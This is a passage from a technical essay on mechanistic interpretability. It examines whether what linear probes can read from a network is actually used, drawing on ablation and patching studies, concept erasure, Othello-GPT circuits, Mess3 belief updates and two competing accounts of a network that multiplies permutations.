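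The network may have needed depth earlier, to find the top bracket, which is the most recent opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth. In ( [ { }, the current depth is 2 and the opening brackets have depths 1, 2 and 3, so this method correctly picks the square one. Depth is easy to compute as the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. A head that spreads its attention over all earlier tokens can supply such a count, and the first layer's head does spread its attention broadly. This does not prove that the network works this way. But if it does, depth is still in the stream after the second layer has found the bracket, and erasing it at that point would change nothing.

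An experiment in the study's appendix tests the earlier step, which determines where an attention head attends. The head turns the state at each position into a query and a key, and it attends where the query and key match well. Sharma and colleagues translated the probe directions into the space of queries and keys and removed them there, before queries and keys were matched. Attention to the top bracket fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions, by 0.82 for 16 and by 0.89 for 32. They acknowledge that the attention mechanism probably uses the geometry that the probes read.

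This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the network does not use the decoded variables. The evidence against that claim would be stronger if the study had reported the effect of removing random directions from the queries and keys. Removing random directions from the residual stream did severe damage, so general damage may also explain some of the fall in attention. The subspaces also have at least 8 dimensions, while the depth probe has only one direction, so the experiment probably concerns distance more than depth.

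Another result in the appendix shows that the ablation can easily miss a variable the network uses. Removing the direction for the top bracket from the residual stream had a much smaller effect than blocking attention. Sharma and colleagues infer that the network uses the top bracket in its attention pattern rather than in the residual stream. But the output layer's only input is the final state of the stream, and it nearly always picks the right closing bracket, so that state must contain the type of the top bracket and the output layer must use it. The ablation evidently failed to remove this information, probably because one direction doesn't hold all the differences between 20 types of bracket.

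### Why the patching recovery had to be perfect

Sharma and colleagues also used activation patching to find out when the network retrieves the bracket type. They changed the type of an opening bracket, kept the cases where the network then predicted the wrong partner, and copied clean activations back into the corrupted run. At the position where the network predicts the closing bracket, copying the stream from before the second layer's attention restored none of the clean behaviour, while copying it from just after restored 100%.

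The 100% follows from the architecture, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. After the second layer's attention, each remaining step works on one position at a time, so if these steps receive the clean state they must produce the clean output, whatever algorithm the network has learned. The zero is the informative result because the architecture does not guarantee it. It shows that the correct bracket type had not yet reached this position when the second layer's attention began.

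Blocking a random position other than the top bracket has little effect because the top bracket receives about 98% of the attention and the other position usually receives almost none. Blocking the top bracket removes its information and also changes what the head copies. Attention weights must add up to one, so the remaining 2% grows about fiftyfold, and the head copies from brackets that normally receive little attention. The experiment still shows that the connection to the top bracket is necessary, but it compares a connection with a variable, and the network may need the variable to choose the connection.

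### What "not used" can mean

"The network does not use depth" could mean that the output layer does not read depth from the final state, which the ablation supports, or that the attention head does not need depth to find the top bracket, which the ablation did not test. Depth might also matter for predictions that the score leaves out, such as recognising that no bracket is left to close. Anyone who claims that information is unused should therefore say where the information is, which later step might have read it, and which behaviour they measured.

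The same ablation can give the opposite result on a different task. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) studied one-layer transformers on strings in which each type of bracket must balance but different types can cross, so ( [ ) ] is valid. The network had to predict every token that could legally come next. A closing bracket is legal exactly when the depth for its type is above zero, so the output layer needs depth for this task. Singh removed the main direction of a depth probe from the final state and passed the result straight to the output layer. With six types of bracket, the proportion of strings for which the network's predictions were right at every position fell to almost zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

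The collapse is this large partly because the measure requires every token in a string to be right. A network that was right at 90% of positions, with independent errors, would get only about 6% of 26-token strings entirely right. Still, the contrast with random directions is good evidence that the output layer uses this direction. Together with the bracket study, this result suggests that depth information in the final state matters when the next step depends on it.

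A convincing negative result needs a test that would have come out differently if the network had used the variable. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, ran such a test on ten-layer transformers that find one digit of a number in another base. The input is a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from zero on the right. The answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. For N = 200, B = 9 and D = 1, we divide 200 by 9 to get 22 and take the remainder after dividing 22 by 9, which is 4.

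Linear probes read the rounded quotient (22 in the example) at the position of D with R² = 0.96, compared with only 0.50 for a regression on the raw values of N, B and D. However, the probes also did well on untrained networks. The results could mean that the network computes the quotient at D and sends it to the answer.

Darade and Thorat checked this by replacing what the answer positions read from the position of D with what they would have read on another input. Suppose the other input has N = 300 and the same B and D. Its quotient is 33 and its answer is 6, so if the answer positions read the quotient, the output should change from 4 to 6. In the experiment, replacements from inputs that differed only in N or only in B never changed the answer. Replacements from inputs that differed only in D produced the other input's answer 99.84% of the time. The answer positions therefore read which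 digit to report from the position of D and don't use the quotient there.

The last result shows that the replacement works, so the failures with N and B are informative. But this evidence concerns only one route. The network must still combine N, B and D somewhere, and Darade and Thorat found that it does so mostly at the answer positions, in a computation they did not fully work out.

### Used but hard to read

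A probe can also miss information that affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies a vision transformer that counts the black shapes in images containing 1 to 10 of them. The network has one token for each patch of the image and a separate CLS token, from which it predicts the count. After 225 passes through the data, it made no errors on the training or test images.

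One experiment used an image with two objects, A and B, and a copy with B removed. The network should answer 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Copying the middle-layer activation at A from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though A is in both images. Copying in the reverse direction changed it from 2 to 1. Linear probes on object tokens in these layers could read the count only weakly.

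In the final layers, by contrast, probes read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens had no effect. Probes also read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers.

As in the bracket study, timing explains some of these differences. An object token can affect the model's answer only through later attention to it. Its state after the last attention step therefore cannot affect the answer, however well a probe reads the count from it. A patch to the CLS token in a middle layer can come too early, because later attention adds information from the unpatched objects and may override the change. Huang and Chang suggest a similar explanation and call it preliminary.

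The weak probes are harder to interpret. They may have needed more data, since they had about 750 training images and 768 numbers per activation. They may also have had the wrong target, as the first linear probes of Othello-GPT did. The object tokens might hold a partial count, for example, or some other quantity that later layers turn into a count. Patches on images with more objects fit this idea, since copying the rectangle's token from a three-object image into a one-object image raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, but they tested only one trained network.

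### Readable inside and outside the circuit

If probe accuracy were a good guide to what a model uses, it should at least be higher in the components that a circuit search keeps. van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, tested this on a transformer for symbolic regression, which takes a table of numbers and writes a formula that fits them. They searched for the components the transformer needs to write a particular operator, such as sine or logarithm. They found 28 circuits, 13 of which passed their tests for faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

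For each circuit, they trained small non-linear probes on ten components inside it and ten outside to predict whether the formula contained the operator. Four typical results follow.

| Operator | Accuracy inside the circuit | Accuracy outside | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 94% | 93% | 0.66 |
| Cosine | 98% | 97% | 0.40 |
| Addition | 95% | 90% | 0.21 |
| Logarithm | 96% | 88% | 0.015 |

Only two of the 28 comparisons, both for the logarithm, had a p-value below 0.05. With this many comparisons, we would expect one or two by chance even if there were no real differences. Probes would therefore have been little help in finding these circuits.

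The readable information outside the circuit is not enough for the network to predict the sine operator. Probes on the components outside the circuit were 93% accurate, but when van Breda and Acar replaced the activations inside the circuit with averages, sine was never among the network's top three predictions. When they instead replaced all the activations outside the circuit, sine was always in the top three.

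But components outside the circuit may still contribute when the whole network runs, because the search, like ACDC, can discard one of two copies that the network normally uses together. Which components the search keeps also depends on how activations are replaced. The logarithm circuit had 50 components when activations were replaced with averages, and 84 when they were replaced with activations from inputs with other operators.

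*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap inside a single probe. It takes a language model that judges whether statements are true or false, splits its activations into sparse-autoencoder features, and changes groups of those features. Many features with weight in the probe are mainly readouts and have little influence on the model's behaviour.

### Erasing everything a probe can read

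The ablations in the bracket study may have failed because they removed too little. *Refit the Probe* describes a simple way to check this by training a new probe after the ablation and seeing whether it can still read the variable. Jiang ran this check on small transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models (another architecture for sequences), and the new probes recovered the original accuracy in every reported case. For a transformer that predicts bracket depth, probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the ablation, even though removing the direction reduced the network's accuracy on the task by almost a third.

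Jiang explains this with a layer h = (y, y) that holds the same bit twice. If the probe reads the first copy, removing its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second. Task performance drops if the next step reads the first copy, but not if it reads the second. The information is still in the layer either way, so neither result shows whether the network needs it. The same problem affects Singh's suggestion that the collapse in accuracy points to there being no other encodings of depth, because there may be others that the output layer does not read.

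Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, does not stop at one direction. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, describe the procedure, which alternates between probing and erasing:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove from the activations the directions that the probe reads.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than chance.
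4. Run the rest of the network on the erased activations and measure how its behaviour changes.

Jiang found that two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy after this kind of erasure, but under 3% when random subspaces of the same size were erased. One of these models had lost only 0.02% on the parity task when Jiang removed a single direction. The variable was the answer to the task, so it is unsurprising that the models needed it. The result is mainly useful as a calibration, because it shows that removing one direction can miss a variable the network must use.

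LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) replaces the repeated probing with a single formula. It makes the average activation the same for every value of the property while changing the activations as little as possible. Under the usual training losses, a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if these averages are equal.

Neither method erases information that only a non-linear probe can read. In the two-bit layer, the average state is (0.5, 0.5) whether a XOR b is 0 or 1. LEACE would therefore leave the layer unchanged, even if the next layer computed the answer from a XOR b.

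### How erasure can mislead

Erasure can also remove information that the network does use. Suppose that in the two-bit network that outputs a and ignores b, the two bits now agree on 90% of inputs. Amnesic probing for b first removes the second unit. A new probe can still predict b from the first unit with 90% accuracy, so the procedure removes that unit too. The network then always outputs 0, and its accuracy falls to 50%. This drop makes it seem that the network used b, although it used only a.

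LEACE does better here. It sets the second unit to 0.5 and changes the first to

a − 0.8(b − 0.5)

which is 0.6 for the state (1,1), 0.4 for (0,0), 1.4 for (1,0) and −0.4 for (0,1). If we round the output to the nearer of 0 and 1, it still equals a in all four cases, and the experiment correctly finds that the network does not need b.

Random controls cannot show whether erasing one variable also damaged others that correlate with it, because a random subspace has no special overlap with those variables. They can detect only the damage from removing many dimensions. For bracket depth, Jiang found that erasing random subspaces began to do noticeable harm above 32 of 128 dimensions. In the modular-arithmetic experiments by Lepori and colleagues, amnesic probing for a + b caused collateral damage.

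Erasure may also create activations that the network never produces in normal use. The first unit in our example should be 0 or 1, but LEACE gives it values such as 1.4 and −0.4. Rounding deals with these, but a later layer with several non-linear steps might respond to them in ways unrelated to b, and its errors would then reflect the strange input rather than the missing information. Patching from a real run, as Darade and Thorat did, reduces this risk because the network does produce each copied piece, though the combination may still be new to it.

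A backup pathway can hide the network's use of a variable, as the spare copy of *a* did in the two-bit network. Sharma and colleagues also trained four copies of their two-layer network to make a verb agree with its subject in simple sentences. In three copies, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, some of the information also arrived through the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when they blocked both routes.

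Erasing information from a network and measuring the change in accuracy gives weak evidence of whether the network uses that information, unless researchers can rule out other explanations. Accuracy may drop because the erasure damaged something else, or stay the same because the network has a backup. Millière and Buckner define causes by what would change if one variable changed while all the others stayed fixed, but an erasure rarely keeps the others fixed.

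### Changing the variable instead of removing it

Supporters of probing can reply that these are problems with removing information, and that their best evidence comes from edits whose effects were predicted, such as the edits to Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

Millière and Buckner describe a similar experiment, which tests whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses to make verbs agree with their subjects. In "the keys that the man holds are", for example, "are" must agree with "keys", which is outside the clause, and not with "man". The researchers erase the information about whether a word is inside the clause, then push the activation towards "inside" or "outside". According to linguistic theory, the wrong value should increase agreement errors and the right value should reduce them. General damage should increase errors in both cases, so a reduction with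 the right value is evidence that the model uses the information as the theory describes.

A successful edit seems to show that the network uses the readable information, even if researchers haven't found the complete circuit. The subspace-patching illusion is still a risk, so researchers should also check the edited direction in ordinary runs. A failed edit is much weaker evidence that the information is unused, because the network may have a second copy of it or may have already used it before the edit.

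An edit could also help settle the question about depth in the bracket networks, where Sharma and colleagues removed depth but did not change it to another value. Researchers could change the depth at the last position of ( [ { } from 2 to 1 before the second layer's attention. If the head finds the top bracket by matching depths, it should then attend to the round bracket instead of the square one, and the network should wrongly predict a round closing bracket.

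## Whether knowing the internal state tells us how it is computed

Even when an edit shows that a network uses a variable, we may not know how the network calculates it. In the parity example, the final layer looked the same whether the earlier layers had combined the bits one by one, combined them in pairs or counted the ones.

Othello-GPT and the transformers trained on Mess3 can help show how much this matters. In both cases, researchers probed the internal state before they studied the circuit, so we can compare what we would infer from the probes with the circuits found later.

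### Tracing a probe's direction back to its source

A linear probe is useful to anyone looking for a circuit. Because the residual stream is a running total, a probe's reading of it is also a sum:

p·x = p·(embedding) + p·(each head's output) + p·(each MLP's output)

where p is the probe's direction. Each term is one part's contribution to the reading, and a researcher can look for the large terms and ask what produced them. A non-linear probe's reading does not split up this way. When Nanda and colleagues changed the target from "black" to "mine", they therefore also made the board much easier to trace.

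Nanda and colleagues began with the "empty" direction. Discs change colour in Othello but never leave the board, so a tile outside the centre is empty exactly when nobody has played there. To track empty tiles, the network only has to pass on which moves have appeared. To check whether it does this, they multiplied each move's embedding by the matrices that determine what a first-layer head copies. This gives the vector that the head writes when it attends to that move, which should mean "played", the opposite of "empty". Over the 60 playable tiles, its average cosine similarity with the "empty" direction was −0.862. Exactly opposite directions would give −1, and two random directions in a 512-dimensional space usually give a value within 0.1 of zero.

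This calculation needs only the weights and the probe, but the activations are consistent with it. The probe separates empty from occupied tiles with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention layer, where each position contains only its own move, and with 98.9% accuracy just after that layer. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the move A4 with another move in 4,569 partial games and measured how each first-layer head's contribution to the probe's reading for A4 changed. Some heads responded only when the player about to move had played A4, and others only when the opponent had.

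These heads attend to every second move, counting back from the current one, so they collect one player's moves. This is evidence for the labels "mine" and "yours" that doesn't depend on any probe's accuracy.

### Working out whose disc it is

Ownership is harder to compute. The obvious algorithm keeps a board and flips the trapped discs after each move. Each update depends on the board left by the previous move, and a game can have 60 moves. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, too few to make one update per layer in a game that long.

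The network also cannot look up the board it computed at the previous move, as a commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, by Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), explains. Suppose the network finishes computing each board at layer 5. An attention head can read the previous finished board only after layer 5, when the current board should also be finished. Heads in earlier layers can read only unfinished boards.

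Lin and colleagues found one of the rules that the network uses instead. It belongs to neuron 421 in the MLP of layer 1, the second of Othello-GPT's eight layers. If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the readings for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is correct if the move trapped discs on B4 and C4, because "yours" means the player who just moved, the opponent of the player about to move.

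The network uses two suppressions to check whether B4 is occupied. While B4 is empty, a neuron in layer 0 suppresses neuron 421. Once someone has played B4, three attention heads suppress the layer 0 neuron, so neuron 421 can fire.

This rule of thumb checks that B4 and C4 are occupied but not whose discs are on them, so it can fire when A4 was legal because of a different line and the discs on B4 and C4 did not flip. Later layers usually correct the mistake, but the board reading takes longer to settle. The neuron applies the rule only to these tiles, not to other rows.

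Lin and colleagues saw the readings for individual tiles rise and fall repeatedly across layers 0 to 4, as we would expect if many fallible rules were adding to and cancelling one another. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* examines one small circuit in detail but leaves open whether the whole board comes from circuits like it. Lin and colleagues call the collection of heuristics their best guess and do not rule out a single compact algorithm alongside it.

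He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a circuit that does check colours. They studied a smaller Othello network, with six layers and 1.2 million parameters, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every attention layer and MLP. This let them split a feature's value into contributions from earlier features, much as one splits a linear probe's reading.

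In one game, White played the eighth move and turned over a black disc. Three features in the first attention layer corresponded to three moves on one line, and the heads added information about which player had made each move. The MLP in the next layer combined these features like an AND gate, registering the middle disc as turned over only when the line was white, black, white.

He and colleagues claim this only for the inputs they examined. For another feature in the same game, the three largest contributors accounted for only a small part of its value, although most of the rest had similar meanings. To trace through an MLP, their method also holds the MLP's non-linear gates fixed at the values they take on that input. The average overlap between its five most important contributors and those found by patching was 0.68, where 1 means identical sets. Neither their method nor patching can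 identify both inputs of an OR gate. ACDC had the same weakness on the network with a spare copy of a.

Their sparse autoencoders found every *type* of feature that probes had found, without being given labels, but not necessarily every tile in every state. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite a report by Huben and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features. Such methods can also find properties that nobody had probed for. For example, *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* reports features for a tile's stability, which reflects longer-term control of the board.

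### From the board to the legal moves

Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, or about 17 for each playable tile. They tested whether individual MLP neurons fire when one of a small group of patterns is present. In layers 4 to 6, neurons tied to a single move accounted for 75.2% of the patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. A score that high requires a neuron to fire on nearly all the right boards and on few others.

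The effect of removing such a neuron depends on its layer. In layers 3 to 6, removal lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and hardly changed the probabilities of other moves. In layer 7, removal raised the matching move's probability by 15%. Training on random legal moves rewards giving every legal move the same probability, so Lin and colleagues suggest that the last layer reduces probabilities that are too high.

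Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each MLP neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from at most four yes-or-no questions, such as "is E2 yours?" or "did the latest move turn over D3?" The paths that lead to high activations give a readable rule of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)". In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

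They then replaced these neurons' activations with the trees' predictions, much as researchers had replaced neurons with formulas in the modular-addition network. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the neurons or fixed their activations at their averages, performance dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. So the trees capture much of what these neurons contribute.

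Singh and colleagues also ran a finer test of whether the neurons serve the particular patterns in their rules. For each tile, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, a target and a control. They switched off the neurons whose rules matched the target, then compared boards with only the target pattern to boards with only the control. These are the results for the 48 tiles outside the central 4 × 4 block.

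| Effect on the legal move | Target pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Probability below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Probability below 1% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The difference is tenfold at the strictest threshold but only twofold for the average fall in probability. In about two thirds of the target cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability. The neurons contribute to the moves their rules describe, but Singh and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the network do too. When all 60 tiles are included, the difference at the strictest threshold shrinks to about fourfold (5.8% against 1.5%), perhaps because the tiles near the centre share more of their mechanism.

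More than half of the layer's neurons also fall below the 0.7 threshold. Some may follow rules too long for a tree to capture with four questions, and some may not follow rules at all. Singh and colleagues point to Maar's (2025) *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, which describes circuits that carry changes of ownership across many moves. A tree fitted to one neuron at a time would miss these circuits.

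### Legal moves without a finished board

Late in the game, the board often does not become readable before the legal moves do, which suggests that the network does not always compute the board first. Nanda and colleagues found this by comparing the earliest layer at which the probe had all 64 tiles right with the earliest layer at which all the network's top predictions were legal. To get predictions from each earlier layer, they applied the network's final output layer to it.

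The legal moves began to come first around move 30, and came first more often towards the end of the game. The test is strict for the board, because a probe that is right on 99% of tiles, with independent errors, gets all 64 right only about 53% of the time. But the looser tests mentioned earlier gave the same result.

The network has less need of the full board late in the game, when few tiles are empty and most of those are legal moves. It could combine "empty" with a simple fact about the neighbouring tiles. Nanda and colleagues also suggest that early layers may make a rough prediction that later layers refine using the board. This would explain why edits to the internal board still change late-game predictions.

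However, the two readouts are not equally direct. The network might represent parts of the board in a form that the linear probe misses, so the moves may only appear to come first. Board probes also become less accurate late in the game. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network does not fully compute the board because it has shortcuts, or learned the shortcuts because it has difficulty computing the board.

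Either way, this finding corrects the simple picture in which the network first computes the board and then uses it to compute the moves. A board probe alone could not have shown this, because it does not measure when the network computes the moves.

### Whether many local rules make a world model

Some recent work on machine understanding uses Othello-GPT as an example of an internal model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the network keeps an up-to-date representation of the board, as opposed to superficial statistics. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes Othello as a process that updates a board after each move, and credits the network with an internal model of the board and the rules.

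The circuits support the claim about the board better than the claim about the rules. Neuron 421 changes a reading that many other neurons also change, and later neurons use that reading to find legal moves. This fits Nanda's description, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, of many early circuits computing one board that many later circuits use. It also fits Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, which requires a simple map from activations to the board but does not restrict how the network computes the board.

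But the network pieces together each board from the move list, partly with rules that are sometimes wrong, and does not seem to run the update process that defines the game. Lin and colleagues suggest that the imperfect rules could explain why the network still occasionally makes illegal moves. They propose checking whether its errors occur on boards that the rules handle badly.

A commenter on their post replies that even an exact algorithm can look like a collection of local rules when a network runs it in parallel. For example, a circuit that adds two binary numbers in a fixed number of steps cannot pass a carry from digit to digit, so it needs a separate formula for each digit. The carry into a digit is 1 if some lower digit produces a carry and every digit in between passes it on. Written out, this is a long list of "(this and this) or (that and that)", the same form as Singh and colleagues'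 descriptions of neurons, and someone who saw only the list might call it a bag of heuristics.

The commenter suggests asking whether a short description generates the whole list. The two halves of Othello-GPT look different by this standard. The 1,036 legality patterns all follow from one rule about trapped discs, and the network has accurate neurons for most of them, so the second half comes close to a written-out algorithm. Neuron 421's rule leaves out the colours that the real rule depends on, and no one has found a similar template for the first half.

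The training data also matters, so a conclusion about one trained network may not hold for the same architecture trained on other games. Cao and colleagues describe work by Vafa and colleagues on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. This network can accept a move after one opening and reject the same move after another opening that leads to the same board. If a small fraction of the moves in a game are replaced by other legal moves, it produces mostly invalid games. The version trained on random games did not have these failures.

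Cao and colleagues also looked for the rules themselves in the activations of the version trained on random games. They distinguished three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied tile, trapping no discs, and playing a move legal only for the other player. Linear probes on layer 5 separated legal from illegal moves and the three kinds from one another. The directions for "legal" and "illegal" were nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.83.

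They then built a detector that needs no labels. It measures how far the activations move from one position to the next, relative to the usual distance at that stage of a game. It then compares the four steps before a suspected violation with the four that begin at it. These relative distances tend to shrink after an illegal move. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, the detector ranks the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This rises to 75% when it uses features from one kind of sparse autoencoder.

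These results show that the activations contain information about legality. But any network that predicts legal moves well has to distinguish them from illegal ones, whether it applies the rule of the game or many special cases. The results therefore do not help us choose between these two accounts of how the network computes legality. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to later work.

### What attention can compute in Mess3

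Mess3 allows a cleaner comparison because the theory specifies the correct internal state exactly. Shai and colleagues found that a transformer's final activations contain the belief states that Bayes' rule produces. But Bayes' rule updates the belief one token at a time, while attention reads all the past tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studied how a one-layer transformer handles this difference.

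Their version of Mess3 has two adjustable numbers. At each step the hidden state switches to each of the other two states with probability x, and the new state emits its own preferred token with probability α. Without any tokens to go on, the best belief is π = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). An attention head can add up one contribution from each past token, but it cannot multiply the evidence from different tokens together, as Bayes' rule does. The natural substitute is to start from π and add a separate correction for each token:

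r = π + Σₛ [P(current state | token s) − π]

The sum runs over the positions s = 1 to d, where d is the current position. If z is the token at position s, then

P(current state | token s) = πT⁽ᶻ⁾Tᵈ⁻ˢ / (πT⁽ᶻ⁾**1**)

where T⁽ᶻ⁾ is the token's matrix, as before, and T is the sum of the three token matrices, which gives the probability of moving between each pair of states. Each correction depends on one token and its distance from the current position. Piotrowski and colleagues call the result a constrained belief.

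Take x = 0.15 and α = 0.6. After a single A, the belief is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so the correction is (0.267, −0.133, −0.133). One step later, T has mixed the states. The hidden state stays put with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. Because the three entries v₁, v₂ and v₃ of a correction add up to zero, the first becomes

0.7v₁ + 0.15(v₂ + v₃) = 0.7v₁ − 0.15v₁ = 0.55v₁

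and the others shrink in the same way. In general, the factor is 1 − 3x for each step. A token's influence therefore falls to 55% of its original size after one step, 30% after two, 17% after three and 5% after five.

We can now compare the constrained belief with the true one. The table gives the value for state 1.

| Tokens so far | Constrained belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
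| A A | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| A A A | 0.827 | 0.788 |
| A B | 0.347 | 0.316 |
| A long run of A | 0.926 | 0.818 |

The sum overcounts repeated evidence. After one A, another A is less surprising and should change the belief less, but the formula gives every A the same initial weight. With the Mess3 matrices used earlier (x = 0.05, α = 0.85), two As would give state 1 a value of 1.29, which cannot be a probability.

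Piotrowski and colleagues found that the trained transformer follows this scheme closely. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the attention weights barely depended on the tokens and fell by a factor of about 0.55 with each step back. The vectors the head copies formed three clusters, one for each token, pointing to the corners of the belief triangle. The activations just after attention therefore formed a fractal, but a different one from that of the true belief states. The match with the scheme was close for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and gradually worsened outside that range.

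The MLP then turns the constrained beliefs into nearly correct ones. It works on each position separately, so it cannot use the earlier tokens again. It stretches some regions of the fractal and compresses others until the points are close to their true places. Piotrowski and colleagues can predict the figures before and after this step, but they have no formula for how the MLP turns the first into the second. They also cannot explain why the embeddings at the first two positions point opposite to the predicted direction.

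Their most striking prediction is for x above 1/3, where 1 − 3x is negative. At x = 0.5 the hidden state changes at every step, so evidence for state 1 now is evidence against state 1 at the next step. Successive corrections are multiplied by 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head cannot produce these alternating signs, but two heads can if they copy opposite vectors, one for even distances and the other for odd distances.

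As predicted, transformers with one head learned an incomplete version of the belief geometry and were worse at predicting tokens. With a second head, the geometry matched the theory, and the two heads divided the computation as expected. This evidence comes from weights, attention patterns and retraining rather than from edits to a trained network. Still, a prediction about how many heads a network needs is hard to get right by chance, and nothing in the original belief-state probe suggested it.

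### When a probe can stand in for a circuit

A probe is enough to answer some questions. For example, to find out which moves Othello-GPT would predict if a disc were white instead of black, a researcher can use the probe to edit the network's internal board state and check its predictions. Tracing neuron 421 would add little. But working out which boards the network is likely to make mistakes on, or whether one attention head is enough for a new Mess3 process, requires knowing how the network computes its state.

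Probes also made the later work on Othello much easier. They supplied the directions that Nanda and colleagues traced, and the "mine" and "yours" labels in the decision trees. If the labels had been "black" and "white", every rule about ownership would have needed a separate version for each player, and trees limited to four questions would probably have fitted far fewer neurons. A poor probe target can therefore make a simple circuit look complicated.

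In Mess3, the constrained and true beliefs in the table are close, so a regression might predict the true belief quite well from the activations just after attention. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that attention had already carried out Bayes' rule, and overlook what the MLP does. Piotrowski and colleagues avoided this mistake by working out what attention alone could compute and comparing the activations with that as well.

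Checking whether the network uses a readable state is also worthwhile before tracing a circuit from it. Hazineh and colleagues found that even a one-layer Othello network encodes the board linearly, but that only deeper networks use that encoding to predict moves. A researcher could therefore trace how the one-layer network computes the encoding and still learn little about how it chooses its moves.

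## Whether two different explanations of one network can both pass the tests

Two groups studied the same kind of small network on the same permutation task and reported different algorithms, each with experiments to support its account. Their disagreement is a reason to doubt what researchers who trace circuits usually assume, that there is one right account of how a network works and that thorough tests would reject any other.

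### Two accounts of how a network multiplies permutations

A permutation rearranges a fixed number of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, together called S₅. We multiply two permutations by carrying out one after the other, and the result is also a permutation. The product xy means y first, then x. For example, with three places, suppose y swaps the objects in places 1 and 2, while x moves the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in 2 to 3, and the one in 3 to 1. An object that starts in place 1 goes to place 2 under y and then to place 3 under x, so xy moves it from 1 to 3. The product also leaves the object in place 2 where it is and moves the one in place 3 to place 1.

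The network receives x and y and scores each possible answer z. Each neuron in its one hidden layer adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The score for z is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, plus a constant specific to z.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed the matrix account in 2023. We can assign each permutation a matrix so that multiplying the matrices for x and y gives the matrix for xy, much as the modular-addition network represents numbers as rotations. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for x and y, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes z. If z is the right answer, the final product is the identity matrix, which has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The network scores each z by the product's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries,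 which is largest for the identity matrix.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. A coset here is a set of permutations that share a property, such as moving place 1 to place 5. They found that the number a neuron receives from x takes only a few values, one for each coset, as does the number from y. In one example, these values are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

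Such a neuron can test whether xy moves place 1 to place 5, which happens only if y moves 1 to the place that x moves to 5. The number from y depends on where y moves 1, and the number from x depends on which place x moves to 5. When the two places match, the numbers are opposites, such as 4 and −4, and the neuron outputs 0. A positive output therefore means that xy does not move 1 to 5, so the output layer can lower the score of every z that does. S₅ has 25 pairs of a starting place and a final place, and testing all of them is enough to identify any permutation.

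The two accounts are hard to tell apart because they predict similar scores. In the simplest matrices for permutations, each row and column has a single 1. With these matrices, the trace in the matrix account is the number of places that xy and z move to the same destination. The coset account also counts these agreements, so if xy and z agree on two of five places, both accounts give 2. Chughtai and colleagues cited the correlation between the network's scores and the trace as evidence that the network multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues later proved that counting shared cosets can produce the same correlation.

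Stander and colleagues also looked for the matrices in the weights and found no sign that the network looks them up or multiplies them. The one exception was a 1 × 1 matrix, which is +1 for permutations built from an even number of exchanges and −1 for those built from an odd number. The matrix account also did not explain why almost all the neurons in 228 trained networks responded to cosets. To test their own account, they altered 128 networks trained on S₅ in several ways.

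| Change to the network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the embeddings of x and y | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of the number from x or from y | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% |
| Replace negative totals with their absolute value instead of 0 | 100% |

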